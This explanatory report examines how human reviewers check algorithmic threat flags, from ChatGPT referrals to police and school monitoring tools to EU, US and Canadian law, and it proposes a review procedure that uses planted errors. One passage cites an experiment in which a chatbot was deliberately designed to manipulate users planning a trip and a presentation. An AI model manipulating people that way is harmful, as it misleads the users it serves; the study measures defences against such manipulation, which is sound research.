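The man's lawyer denies that the man is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's messages, not ChatGPT's replies. If so, the police had less context than OpenAI's reviewers, who are supposed to read the whole conversation. Replies might show that a user was writing a story with ChatGPT, or that he kept returning to his plan after ChatGPT had told him to get help. Without the replies, an investigator can't properly check the reviewer's judgement.

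It is not yet clear whether this case was a success or a mistake. An innocent man may have spent 54 days in custody, or the referral may have saved a child's life.

### What OpenAI's safety report would need to contain

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026. It is supposed to explain how the company detects and investigates violence, with anonymised examples and "relevant data". OpenAI has not promised any particular figures, and a company choosing its own examples will tend to choose cases that went well.

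Outsiders would need at least the following to judge the review:

| Figure | What readers could learn |
|---|---|
| Flags, and how many of them reviewers dismissed | How many of the software's flags are false alarms |
| Referrals that investigators recommended, and referrals the company made | How often somebody overrules the investigators |
| Time from flag to review, and from review to referral | Whether warnings reach the police in time |
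| What the police found in each case, including "unknown" | How many referrals involved a real threat |
| Results of a second review of some dismissed flags | How many dangerous users reviewers cleared |
| Attacks by people who had used ChatGPT | What the software or the reviewers missed |

Comparing the referrals investigators recommended with those the company made would be especially useful after Tumbler Ridge. If investigators recommended 400 and the company made 200, readers would want to know who turned down the others and why.

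A second review of dismissed flags need not take long. Suppose reviewers dismissed 100,000 flags in six months, and a different team reread 1,000 of them chosen at random. If that team found three cases that the company should have referred, the best estimate would be 300 such cases among all the dismissed flags. With only three cases found, the true number could be anywhere from about 60 to 900, but even that range would be far more informative than a count of referrals.

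OpenAI can't produce the police findings alone, because it often won't know what happened after a referral. O'Leary promised direct points of contact with the Canadian police so that warnings would reach officers quickly. The police could use the same contacts to send results back to OpenAI.

*OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation without a human reviewer if a user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. A false alarm here does much less harm than one that leads to a police visit, so it is reasonable to require less review. But a user who is cut off may continue the conversation somewhere that nobody is watching, so OpenAI should publish how many of these users its staff went on to look at.

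### Monitoring software in schools

Many American schools pay a company to scan what students write in their school accounts. Gaggle, one of the best known, looks for signs of violence, suicide, bullying, drug use and other problems. It says its staff check what the software flags before alerting the school. A school employee then decides what to do, so a case may go through two human reviews.

In August 2025 the Associated Press published figures from a public records request to the school district in Lawrence, Kansas. Gaggle had sent the district more than 1,200 alerts in ten months, and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be false alarms. Over 200 of the false alarms came from pupils' homework. In one photography class, the principal called in pupils because the software had wrongly detected nudity in their pictures.

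If Gaggle's staff checked these alerts as the company describes, most of the alerts that passed the first human review were still false alarms. The staff may not have done the job badly, because an employee of a distant company who reads a violent story can't know that a teacher asked for it, while the teacher can recognise it immediately. The second review helps because the second reviewer knows more about the pupil.

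The false alarm rate of two-thirds in Lawrence is lower than the 92% in the example of 1,000,000 people. But the Lawrence figure covers every kind of alert, and the third that officials took seriously included cases of self-harm and other problems that threatened nobody else. The rate for threats of violence alone could be much higher or lower. The figures also don't show how many pupils in trouble the software missed. The Associated Press noted that companies rarely publish their false alert rates, so the public can learn them only if schools keep their own records.

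Even a reviewer who understands the context may not be free to act on it. The Associated Press described a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee whose friends teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. When they asked about her plans for Thursday, she replied with a joke about killing Mexicans. Gaggle's software flagged the joke, and police arrested her before the morning was over. Her mother says officers strip-searched the girl and that she spent the night in a cell.

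Her mother called the remark stupid but said the context made it obvious that it was not a threat. Gaggle's chief executive said he wished the school had treated it as a chance to teach her. But Tennessee law requires schools to report threats of mass violence to the police. When staff believe they must report every such message, reviewers can establish that the pupil was joking without changing what happens to her.

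### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, a 16-year-old pupil was sitting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. He had just finished a bag of Doritos. Omnilert gun-detection software connected to the school's cameras mistook the crumpled bag for a gun.

Staff in the school district's safety department looked at the image, saw that there was no weapon and cancelled the alert. The principal had also received the alert but did not realise they had cancelled it. She told the school's police officer, who called the local police station for support. Officers arrived with guns drawn, made the boy kneel, handcuffed him, searched him and found no weapon.

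Omnilert acknowledged the false alarm but said the process had worked as intended. The district's superintendent likewise said the software had done its job, which was to raise an alert for people to check. Both statements are reasonable about the software and the first review, since the reviewers quickly reached the right answer, but their review did not help the boy.

In Tumbler Ridge, by contrast, reviewers judged the threat to be real and nobody called the police, if the families' account is right. A study of accuracy would count the reviewers as correct in both cases and miss the errors, which happened in the handoff from the reviewers to the people who had to act.

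Such errors can easily outweigh the reviewers' own. In the example of 1,000,000 people, reviewers correctly dismissed 950 harmless cases and wrongly referred 50 for action. If one dismissal in ten failed to reach the people who act on flags, another 95 harmless people would get a visit from the police. The reviewers also referred 72 dangerous people. If managers rejected half of those referrals, the organisation would act on only 36.

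The Baltimore County error happened partly because the alert went to the principal and the reviewers at the same time. Alerting the principal immediately is useful because a gunman can kill several people in a minute and she may need to lock the doors, but she can do that without sending armed officers to a particular boy. The district could let her act on an unconfirmed alert inside the school while requiring anyone who calls the police to check with the safety department first. In this case, the department would have told her that the object was a bag of crisps. If the gun were real, the check would delay the call by the length of a short conversation.

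## What the law requires of the human reviewer

Most of the rules relevant to threat assessment require an organisation to have a person review the software's result, and some require it to choose a competent reviewer. None clearly requires the organisation to prove that the review catches errors.

### When a score counts as the decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for organisations to avoid this rule by having an employee approve each result.

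A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but it explained only the general method, citing trade secrecy. SCHUFA also argued that the lender had made the decision, though the lender couldn't have explained the score to her either. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that had referred the case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time.

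A separate EU directive, rather than the GDPR, covers police work on crime. It contains a similar rule, which courts may read in the same way. If they do, a Spanish woman denied police protection could argue that officers draw strongly on VioGén, since they keep its risk level about 95% of the time. The police could answer that officers agree with the level because it is usually right.

The judgment also does not require the reviewer to make good decisions. An employee who changed a third of the scores at random would clearly be making her own decisions, even though they would be worse than the software's. If a score counts as the decision, the organisation needs a legal ground for automating it, and the person scored can usually demand that a human look at the case. This is the main remedy even when a human has already reviewed the score but did too little for the review to count.

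### What the EU AI Act bans and what it postpones

The EU's AI Act bans some systems and sets conditions for others it classes as high-risk. Three of its provisions matter most for human reviewers.

| Provision | What it does | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(d) | Bans some crime prediction | 2 February 2025 |
| Article 14 | Requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them | 2 December 2027 |
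| Article 26(2) | Requires organisations that use these systems to assign competent overseers | 2 December 2027 |

The last two were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reports that an amendment, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them along with most other duties for high-risk systems in policing. The ban is in force, but the Act's rules on human oversight do not apply yet.

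#### The ban on profiling

Article 5(1)(d) covers software that uses only profiling or personality traits and characteristics to predict whether someone will commit a crime. Examples of such characteristics in the European Commission's guidelines, as listed by the law firm Stevens & Bolton, include nationality, place of residence, number of children and level of debt. Software may still support a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime if that assessment already rests on objective facts directly linked to the crime.

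It would be illegal for a police force to score residents by their age, address and debts, even if an officer carefully reviewed every score, because the officer would have no facts about a crime to start from. But if detectives already have a witness who saw a man at a robbery, they may use software to help them judge whether he took part.

Most of the tools that courts and prisons use fall between these examples. They predict future offences from earlier arrests or violence as well as personal characteristics, so they do not rely *solely* on profiling. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* therefore concludes that the ban does not outlaw all crime prediction. The Act's list of high-risk systems includes police tools that assess the risk of reoffending or of becoming a victim, which would make little sense if the ban covered them. Some simple tools that add up points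 by fixed rules may not count as AI, in which case neither the ban nor the conditions would apply to them.

The ban can also apply to companies, such as one that acts on behalf of the police or one that predicts crime to meet a legal duty (DLA Piper, 2025). It probably doesn't cover an AI company that scans conversations to enforce its own rules, especially if the software analyzes what users write rather than who they are.

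#### Awareness of automation bias

The European Commission's *Article 14* is unusual because it names a psychological bias. It requires developers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of possible automation bias, understand the system's limits, interpret its output, "disregard, override or reverse" that output, and stop the system.

VioGén might not meet the requirement that reviewers be able to reverse a result, since Spanish officers can raise its risk level but never lower it. The Spanish government could reasonably argue that Article 14 requires such powers only "as appropriate and proportionate", and that a one-way rule protects women from careless officers. But an officer who is sure that a rating is too high would still have no way to correct it.

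The duty to make overseers aware of automation bias looks weak. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the duty falls on the developer, although the bias occurs in the organisation that uses the system and partly depends on how people work there. A developer can put a warning on the screen but can't reduce the overseers' workload.

Laux and Ruschemeier also doubt that regulators could enforce the duty. To prove a reviewer was biased, somebody would have to know what she would have decided without the software, and often what the right answer was. Researchers in Allegheny County could study wrong scores only because a technical fault had produced them. Laux and Ruschemeier want the Act's forthcoming technical standards to refer to current research on how people use AI, which would at least give regulators something more definite to check than awareness.

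Article 26(2) adds that overseers must be competent. Neither it nor Article 14 expressly requires anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch. Article 14 does say that people must be able to oversee the system "effectively", and a court could read that as requiring evidence that they can. No court has had to decide this, because the duty does not apply yet.

The Act is stricter about software that identifies people by their faces or other physical features. Before anyone acts on a match, at least two competent people must separately confirm it. In the earlier example of 1,000,000 people, reviewers pass on 80% of real cases and 5% of false ones. If two reviewers' mistakes were unrelated, requiring both to agree would cut the number of harmless people passed on from 50 to two or three, and the number of dangerous people from 72 to 58. That would be worthwhile in a case like the wrongful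 arrest in Detroit. But European or national law can exempt the police, the users most likely to arrest someone over a wrong match, where lawmakers consider the second check disproportionate.

### Two courts on untested tools

The supreme courts of Canada and Wisconsin have both considered risk tools that nobody had shown to be accurate for the people being scored, and they reached quite different conclusions about what to do.

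Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences, objected to five tools that Canada's prison service used to assess him because researchers had developed and tested them mostly on non-Indigenous people. Canadian law requires the service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that its information about a prisoner is as accurate as possible. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court held that this duty covers the results of risk tools as well as file entries. It found that the service had broken the law because it had known of the concern since 2000 and had not done the research to resolve it.

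The court told the service to find out whether the tools work for Indigenous prisoners if it wanted to keep using them. The court did not find that the tools were biased, and it rejected Ewert's constitutional claims.

Having trained professionals work with these tools did not excuse the service. This seems right, because a psychologist can check that each item on Ewert's form is correct, but she can't tell from his file whether a high score means the same for a Métis man as for other prisoners. Finding that out requires following many prisoners and comparing the results. *Ewert* therefore requires evidence about the tool, but not about the people who review its scores.

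In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged his six-year prison sentence, arguing that he could not contest his score from the risk assessment tool COMPAS because its formula was a trade secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to keep using COMPAS, but not to decide whether somebody goes to prison or for how long. Judges must also give other reasons for the sentence, a requirement that Green thinks leaves the score with no useful purpose.

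The court also required every report containing the scores to warn the judge that:

- the company keeps secret how it weighs the factors
- the scores describe groups and can't pick out a particular high-risk person
- nobody has completed a study of the tool's accuracy in Wisconsin
- some studies suggest that it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk
- the tool needs regular checking as populations change.

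These warnings are true and relevant, but it is hard to know what a judge should do with them. If COMPAS overrates Black defendants' risk, a judge would need to know by how much to be able to correct for it. A judge who ignores the score and one who relies on it completely could both say they had read the warnings. The court did not ask anyone to test whether the warnings change the sentences judges give.

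The Wisconsin court told judges about the gap in the evidence, while the Canadian court told the prison service to fill it. The Canadian ruling depends on the wording of a statute about prisons, so it does not automatically apply to the police, schools or AI companies.

### The therapist's duty to protect

The rules described so far mostly protect people whom software might wrongly rate as dangerous. Other rules cover what someone must do after recognising a real threat.

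In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but it was easy to work out that he meant Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. They did so briefly, thought he seemed rational, and let him go. The psychologist's superior then ordered no further action to detain him. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her two months later.

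In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist must take reasonable care to protect the likely victim of a dangerous patient. Depending on the case, this may mean warning the victim, telling the police or doing something else. The duty applies if the therapist recognises the danger or should have recognised it by the standards of her profession, so it requires her to assess the danger competently. She isn't liable just because a careful assessment turned out to be wrong.

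California later limited therapists' liability to cases where the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. Other states have their own versions of the rule.

AI companies have no such settled duty. Van Dort explains in *Closing the Reporting Gap* that American and Canadian law allow a company to give the police a user's messages in an emergency but do not require it to. American law allows this when the company believes in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure "without delay". This may partly explain why OpenAI looked for an imminent threat before it would call the police. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to report serious threats to life or safety promptly, but it is less clear whether this covers a private conversation with a chatbot.

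Van Dort suggests that companies should have to send serious threats to a central tipline, where independent experts would decide whether to tell the police. American companies already have to report child abuse images in a similar way. Her proposal would take the decision away from a company that may be worried about its reputation. But the experts would still face false flags, and they would need many more staff if companies protected themselves by sending everything. Van Dort admits that the proposal might not resolve cases like Tumbler Ridge, where it was unclear whether the threat was imminent.

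### British Columbia's suit against OpenAI

On 21 September 2026, British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in federal court in San Francisco. They want the company to pay for the public costs of the Tumbler Ridge shooting, including policing, health care and a new school. Sharma (*B.C. sues OpenAI*, 2026) counts the suit as the 38th case in that court against OpenAI over the shooting.

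The province, like the families, alleges that OpenAI's reviewers recommended telling the Canadian police and that the company's leaders refused. It argues that a duty like the one in *Tarasoff* therefore applied. According to Sharma, no court has applied that duty to an AI company.

OpenAI has some good arguments against extending it. A therapist treats a patient and can question him, while OpenAI's reviewers read the messages of somebody they had never met. Therapists also have professional standards that a court can apply, but there is no established profession of chatbot reviewers. The province can reply that the company chose to read the messages and judged them serious enough to ban the user. If the allegations are true, the reviewers recognised the danger, so their competence isn't in question.

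A duty that began only when a reviewer recognised a threat would give companies a reason to review less. *Tarasoff* avoids this problem by making therapists responsible for what they should have noticed. To apply the same standard to a company with hundreds of millions of users, a court would have to decide how many conversations the company should scan and how many people it should employ to read them.

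The province also claims, more narrowly, that OpenAI publicly undertook to detect and refer threats and then did so carelessly. This claim would not require the court to treat OpenAI as a therapist. But the province might have to show that the authorities or the public relied on OpenAI's promises, and a company could avoid such claims in future by promising less.

None of these allegations has been proven, and OpenAI disputes the families' similar account of what its leaders did. The province has not seen the conversations. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that OpenAI turned down the province's request for them. In September, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss dozens of the families' claims, arguing that the cases belong in British Columbia, where many of the witnesses and records are. The province says it sued in California because OpenAI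 made its decision in the United States.

### Canada's Bill C-34

Canada's government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, in June 2026, but it is not yet law. According to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), by 5 December a House of Commons committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year.

The bill would not require AI companies to report threats to the police. McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-34* (2026) explains that a company would have to publish a digital safety plan describing any procedure it has for alerting the police to serious risks, and disclose how often it alerts them. A new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, could issue guidance on when to contact the police, according to GALA's *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms*.

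According to *Canada's Bill C-34* (2026), a chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation immediately if a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone. It would also have to direct him to a crisis service where he can talk to a person straight away. That person would be there to help him, not to review the software's flag or decide whether to warn anyone. The user could also close the window without contacting the service.

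If the bill had been in force in June 2025, OpenAI would have had to interrupt the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations and offer her a crisis line. It would also have had to publish its rule for calling the police, and experts could have criticised that rule before the attack for requiring an imminent threat. But OpenAI could still have applied the rule and not called the police.

A count of police notifications would add little to what OpenAI already publishes, but other parts of the bill could be more useful. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) describes a requirement that companies assess the effectiveness of their safety measures, with penalties of up to $10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater. The Commission could also give accredited researchers access to company data. Together, these provisions could produce the first legally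 mandated evidence on whether reviewers at AI companies catch errors, if the regulations require it.

Those regulations and the Commission do not exist yet. In *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, Geist (2026) quotes an opposition MP who said that, by the government's estimates, appointing the Commission and having it start making rules would probably take 12 to 18 months or more.

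## Features of a review procedure that affect how many errors it catches

Knowing about automation bias does little to protect a reviewer from it. Palo Alto University's *Fairness among clinicians* describes a survey in which nearly all the forensic psychologists thought introspection reduces bias, although research suggests it does not. In *A Forensic Science-Based Model*, DiCiro and Sreenivasan (2025) describe the related mistake of thinking that only unethical or incompetent experts are biased.

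Training reviewers may help somewhat. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* (2020) reports a randomised trial in which mental health professionals trained in common errors of judgement made fewer mistakes on written test cases. But another kind of training did not help medical students. An organisation that wants reviewers to catch more errors probably has to change how they work, and there are at least eight ways to do this.

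| Feature | Error it mainly targets | Closest test | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating the case before seeing the score | Accepting a wrong score | Bail cases | Reviewers may cling to a wrong first impression |
| Written reasons for every decision | Agreeing because it is easier | Planning a trip and a presentation | Time on every case |
| Prompts that force a second look | Accepting a wrong score | Choosing ingredients for meals | Reviewers dislike them and reject more good advice |
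| Explanations of the score | Accepting or rejecting a score blindly | Mental health emergencies and parole | Wrong scores can become more convincing |
| A second independent reviewer | One person's slips | Patients at a forensic hospital | Twice the reading |
| Limits on caseload | Errors from haste | Tissue samples under time pressure | More staff or longer waits |
| Planted errors | Lapses of attention | Airport X-rays | Extra cases, and a danger that somebody acts on one |
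| Sampling of unflagged cases | Threats the software missed | Document searches in lawsuits | Extra cases and less privacy |

Only rating first, explanations and the second reviewer have much evidence from crime or violence cases.

### Rating the case before seeing the score

If the reviewer reads the file and records her own rating before seeing the algorithm's score, she can notice things before the score shapes what she looks for. The organisation also gets a record of what she would have decided alone.

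When Green and Chen compared several arrangements on bail cases, people who worked in this order made the most accurate predictions. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tried it again with 1,096 online workers. Each estimated how likely 50 real defendants were to miss court or commit another crime before trial. Everyone made an estimate alone first. One group never saw the software's score, and another always saw it afterwards. A third saw it only when a second program predicted that it would improve the estimate. If 300 of 1,000 defendants went on to break the terms of their release, the error rates would mean:

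| | Violators missed (of 300) | Others wrongly suspected (of 700) |
|---|---|---|
| Never saw the score | 109 | 368 |
| Always saw it afterwards | 125 | 266 |
| Saw it when the program chose | 154 | 160 |

The selective method did better than always showing the score on the researchers' main measure, which counts both kinds of error equally, but it missed more than half of the violators. It could therefore be the worst of the three methods for threat assessment. The score mostly made people less suspicious. They had wrongly suspected more than half of the harmless defendants to begin with, and trained reviewers might respond differently.

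Reviewers who rate a case before seeing the software's score can still give up a right answer. In Green and Chen's data, people's first estimates were more accurate than the software's 36% of the time, and seeing the score made the estimate worse in about a third of those cases. Reviewers may also keep a wrong answer. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists trusted and accepted an AI's advice about patients more when it matched their own judgement.

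The first rating should include a "cannot tell" option. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people declined to answer 35% of the time without AI advice, but only 1% of the time with it. Paying people for accuracy raised the rate with advice to only 7%. A reviewer who sees the score first may therefore never realise she needs to ask for more facts.

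### Written reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing

Some agencies ask for a written reason only when a reviewer changes the score, as US federal probation does for discretionary overrides. This makes it easier to agree with the score than to change it. The experiment on greenhouse gas figures had a similar imbalance, because participants had to supply the right figure each time they rejected one. Asking for a reason whether or not the reviewer changes the score would remove the imbalance, but that experiment did not test this.

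Requiring a written reply may not make people think harder. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to manipulate them. Without a warning, people followed its manipulative recommendations 71.7% of the time. A warning at the right moment cut this to 53.7%. But people who also had to write a reply to the warning did not do detectably better than those who got no warning. Each group had only 30 people, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit.

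When reviewers must write down their reasons, the resulting record may be more useful than the act of writing. If each reason names a fact, such as "the teacher confirmed that this story was homework", someone can later separate overrides based on new information from those that only weigh the old facts differently. A reason like "I agree with the score" can't be used this way because it names no fact.

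### Prompts that force a second look

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of interrupting quick agreement with an AI, which researchers call cognitive forcing. In the study, 199 people chose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. Some had to decide before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. The three procedures reduced overreliance on wrong advice compared with simply showing the advice and an explanation. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more.

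These prompts take time and can also introduce errors. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) notes that they also made people rely less on correct advice. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 scores are wrong and a prompt helps reviewers catch 20 more of them. If it also makes them reject more than 20 of the 900 correct scores (about 2%), they will make more errors overall.

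De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, gave people only part of an explanation, so that they had to work out the rest. This reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions in shortest-path puzzles and spelling correction. But *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research in which cognitive forcing made automation bias worse, and warns of alert fatigue, in which doctors who get too many alerts stop paying attention to them.

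According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the most effective prompts are often the ones people find most frustrating. A researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* (2025) thinks that professionals in high-stakes work may tolerate more frustration. Still, it seems sensible to reserve the prompts for cases where a mistake is likely, such as when a reviewer has dismissed a long file within a minute.

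### Explanations of the score

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* comes closest to threat assessment. The researchers asked 438 clinicians and 516 other people to read summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line, each about a man in crisis. Participants had to decide whether to send medical help or, if the man might turn violent, the police. The researchers randomly varied the man's race and religion. A biased AI swayed both groups when it recommended what to do, but not when it only flagged the case without a recommendation. Software should therefore probably flag details, such as "this message mentions a knife", without recommending actions, such as "call the police".

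Showing reviewers an AI's evidence and reasoning alongside its verdict can make them less likely to catch its errors. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked facts with various kinds of AI help. When the AI was wrong, seeing its verdict, evidence and reasoning together cut people's odds of answering correctly by about half, compared with no help. The drop was smaller, and not statistically significant, when people saw only the verdict or only the evidence and reasoning.

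*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* argues that people check an AI's output more when checking takes little effort relative to what they gain from it. A link to the three messages that triggered a flag makes checking easier, but a fluent paragraph about why the user is dangerous gives the reviewer a reason to skip the messages.

In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of showing people a chart of the AI's ethnic bias. Their 48 participants made parole decisions alone, with AI advice, and with advice plus the chart. Accuracy stayed at about 60% in all three conditions, which isn't surprising because the advice was designed to be right only half the time. The average gap between a participant's accuracy on Black and white candidates fell from 27 percentage points when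 deciding alone to 17 with advice and 11 with advice plus the chart.

The researchers conclude that the charts made decisions fairer, but their results are close to what luck alone would produce. Each person judged 8 cases alone, 16 with advice and 32 with the chart, and luck produces larger racial gaps when there are fewer cases. Somebody who is right 60% of the time regardless of race would show an average gap of about 27 points over 8 cases, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. The researchers ran a simulation beforehand and decided that the different numbers of cases would not matter.

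#### The case for and against a flag

An explanation usually supports the score, but software could also present the case against it. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this with 192 people who answered hard questions about law, medicine and an invented language. Participants could question a chatbot that answered three of every four questions correctly, and they knew it was usually right. Half of them first read the chatbot's arguments for both possible answers.

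People who had read both arguments did better on the questions that the chatbot got wrong. But overall they were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, and the difference could be due to chance. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had always copied the chatbot.

In a second experiment, people researched an AI's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. A reviewer who searches for more information after seeing a high score may likewise become more confident in a wrong score. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people and AI together had done better than either alone. They concluded that the people had probably helped by knowing things the AI did not. The AI systems in all these experiments were much weaker than current ones, so people are now less likely to know more than the AI about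 law or medicine, but they can still know details of their own work that it does not, such as what homework a teacher has set.

### A second independent reviewer

A second reviewer catches the first reviewer's slips, as long as she doesn't see the first rating. If she sees it, she may defer to it just as she might to the software. At the Dutch forensic hospital, where joint ratings predicted violence best, staff also rated patients separately before agreeing on a joint rating.

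Reading every case twice is expensive, so organisations are tempted to give a second reading only to cases that the first reviewer wants to refer. This removes false alarms but doesn't catch threats that the first reviewer dismissed.

Organisations often judge reviewers by how often they agree with each other. The CSG Justice Center, an American organisation that advises criminal justice agencies, counts agreement in 80% of cases as good. In threat assessment, reviewers could agree that often without reading the flags. The reviewers in the example of 1,000,000 people dismissed about 89% of flags, and two reviewers who each dismissed 89% at random would agree about 80% of the time.

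The Center gives thresholds for kappa, a measure of agreement between reviewers that subtracts the agreement expected from chance. Two reviewers who rated cases at random would have a kappa of about zero. Kappa can be misleading when nearly all the ratings are the same, so it is safer to test reviewers on cases with known answers. The Center recommends that assessors complete at least four or five practice cases, with feedback, before they start work, and that a supervisor review cases twice a year.

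### Limits on caseload

Recchia and colleagues cite a review that found automation bias gets worse when people have more to think about. The study of tissue samples suggested that time pressure may also make errors larger. Neither finding shows how many threat files a person can read in a day before starting to miss errors.

A limit on the number of files reviewed helps only if the organisation also decides what to do with the files that exceed it. It is more honest to let the queue grow, publish the waiting time and provide a separate route for emergencies than to quietly raise the software's threshold.

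### Planted errors

Airport X-ray machines use a system called Threat Image Projection, which inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real bag. The screener is then told that the threat was not real and whether she caught it, and the computer records the result. Airports can therefore measure how many threats each screener catches, even though almost no passengers carry bombs.

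Planted threats may also keep people alert. In a 2005 laboratory experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched pictures for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

An organisation could test reviewers of threat files by taking old cases with known outcomes, changing the names and details, and giving some of them a wrong score. Reviewers should know that there are test cases but not which ones they are. Someone with a list of the test cases must be available at all hours, so that no reviewer sends armed police to respond to one.

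There must also be planted cases with correct scores. Otherwise a reviewer who rejected every score would appear to catch every error.

Tests that use planted cases will probably overstate how many errors reviewers catch. An organisation can only plant cases whose right answer it knows, and these tend to be easier than the ones experts disagree about. If a case ended in an attack, its file may also contain evidence that reviewers would not have had months earlier, unless someone removes the later material.

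### Cases the software did not flag

Reviewers can catch threats the software missed only if someone checks cases it did not flag. Similarly, lawyers who use software to search millions of documents for a lawsuit read a random sample of the documents it rejected.

Plain random sampling does not work for threats because they are too rare. In the example of 1,000,000 people, the software missed 10 dangerous people among the roughly 998,900 it did not flag. Reviewers would have to read about 100,000 of those files to find one of them. If they read 1,000 files and found no dangerous people, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, or about 3,000 people.

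Sampling cases just below the software's threshold, where missed threats are probably concentrated, is much more efficient. But it won't find people whom the software scored very low. To check for those misses, the organisation can take threats it learns about in other ways, such as from a teacher or a relative, and see whether the software had flagged the same people. If the software had flagged 14 of 20 such people, it catches about 70% of the threats that other people notice.

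Sampling harms privacy, since strangers read the messages of people nobody suspects of anything. Removing names before the first reading would reduce the harm, although long conversations often reveal who wrote them.

### A procedure for 1,000 flagged cases a month

Suppose an organisation's software flags 1,000 cases a month, and 80 of them are real threats, the same 8% as in the earlier example. The software also gives each case a risk level. A coordinator who doesn't review cases adds 300 more files:

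- 50 planted errors, of which 25 are dangerous cases with a low score and 25 are harmless cases with a high score
- 50 planted cases with correct scores, half of them dangerous
- 200 real cases from the 4,000 that scored just below the threshold.

The 1,300 files then go through these steps:

| Step | Who | What they see | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. First rating | Two reviewers, separately | The file, without the score or each other's rating | Choose "dismiss", "refer" or "cannot tell", and give a reason |
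| 2. Final rating | The same two reviewers | The score and the passages behind it, without a recommendation | Keep or change the rating, and give a reason either way |
| 3. Sorting | Coordinator | Both ratings and the list of planted cases | Removes planted cases, closes files that both dismissed, and sends the rest to the team |
| 4. Decision | Team from several professions | The file and both reviewers' reasons | Each member writes a rating, then they discuss the case and agree on a plan |

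The 200 unflagged cases skip step 2 because they have no flag to accept or reject. Reviewers don't know during step 1 which files are unflagged. Anyone who sees an immediate danger calls the coordinator at once. The coordinator checks that the case is real and then calls the police.

#### How the organisation settles disagreements

If either reviewer wants to refer a case or is unsure, the case goes to the team. The coordinator first asks for any fact that would settle the matter, such as whether a pupil's story was homework. If the team still disagrees after discussing the case, a named person decides the same day, without using the software's score as a tiebreaker, and records the other view.

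Suppose each reviewer alone would refer 80% of real threats and 5% of harmless cases, and their mistakes are unrelated. Given 80 real threats and 920 harmless cases, one reviewer would send the team 64 real threats and 46 harmless cases. If a referral from either of two reviewers were enough, the team would receive 77 real threats and 90 harmless cases. In practice the gain would be smaller, because both reviewers read the same file and would tend to make the same mistakes.

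#### What it costs

If each reading takes 20 minutes, two readings of 1,300 files take about 870 hours. A reviewer who reads for five hours a day can complete 15 readings a day, or 300 a month, so the organisation needs about nine reviewers to finish in a month. Reading only the 1,000 flagged cases, once each, would take three or four reviewers. An organisation that can't employ nine could limit second readings of dismissed files to a random sample, but it would miss more threats.

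#### How to calculate the share of errors caught

Reviewers catch a planted error if their combined result is right, so a dangerous case must go forward and a harmless one must not. If they catch 40 of the 50, the share is 80%. The usual 95% margin of error for a share *p* of *n* cases is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/50), or 11 percentage points. The true share is probably somewhere between 69% and 91%. The organisation should also report the two kinds of error separately:

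| Planted error | Caught in one month | Share | Margin after one month | Margin after six months at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous case, low score | 21 of 25 | 84% | ±14 points | ±6 points |
| Harmless case, high score | 19 of 25 | 76% | ±17 points | ±7 points |
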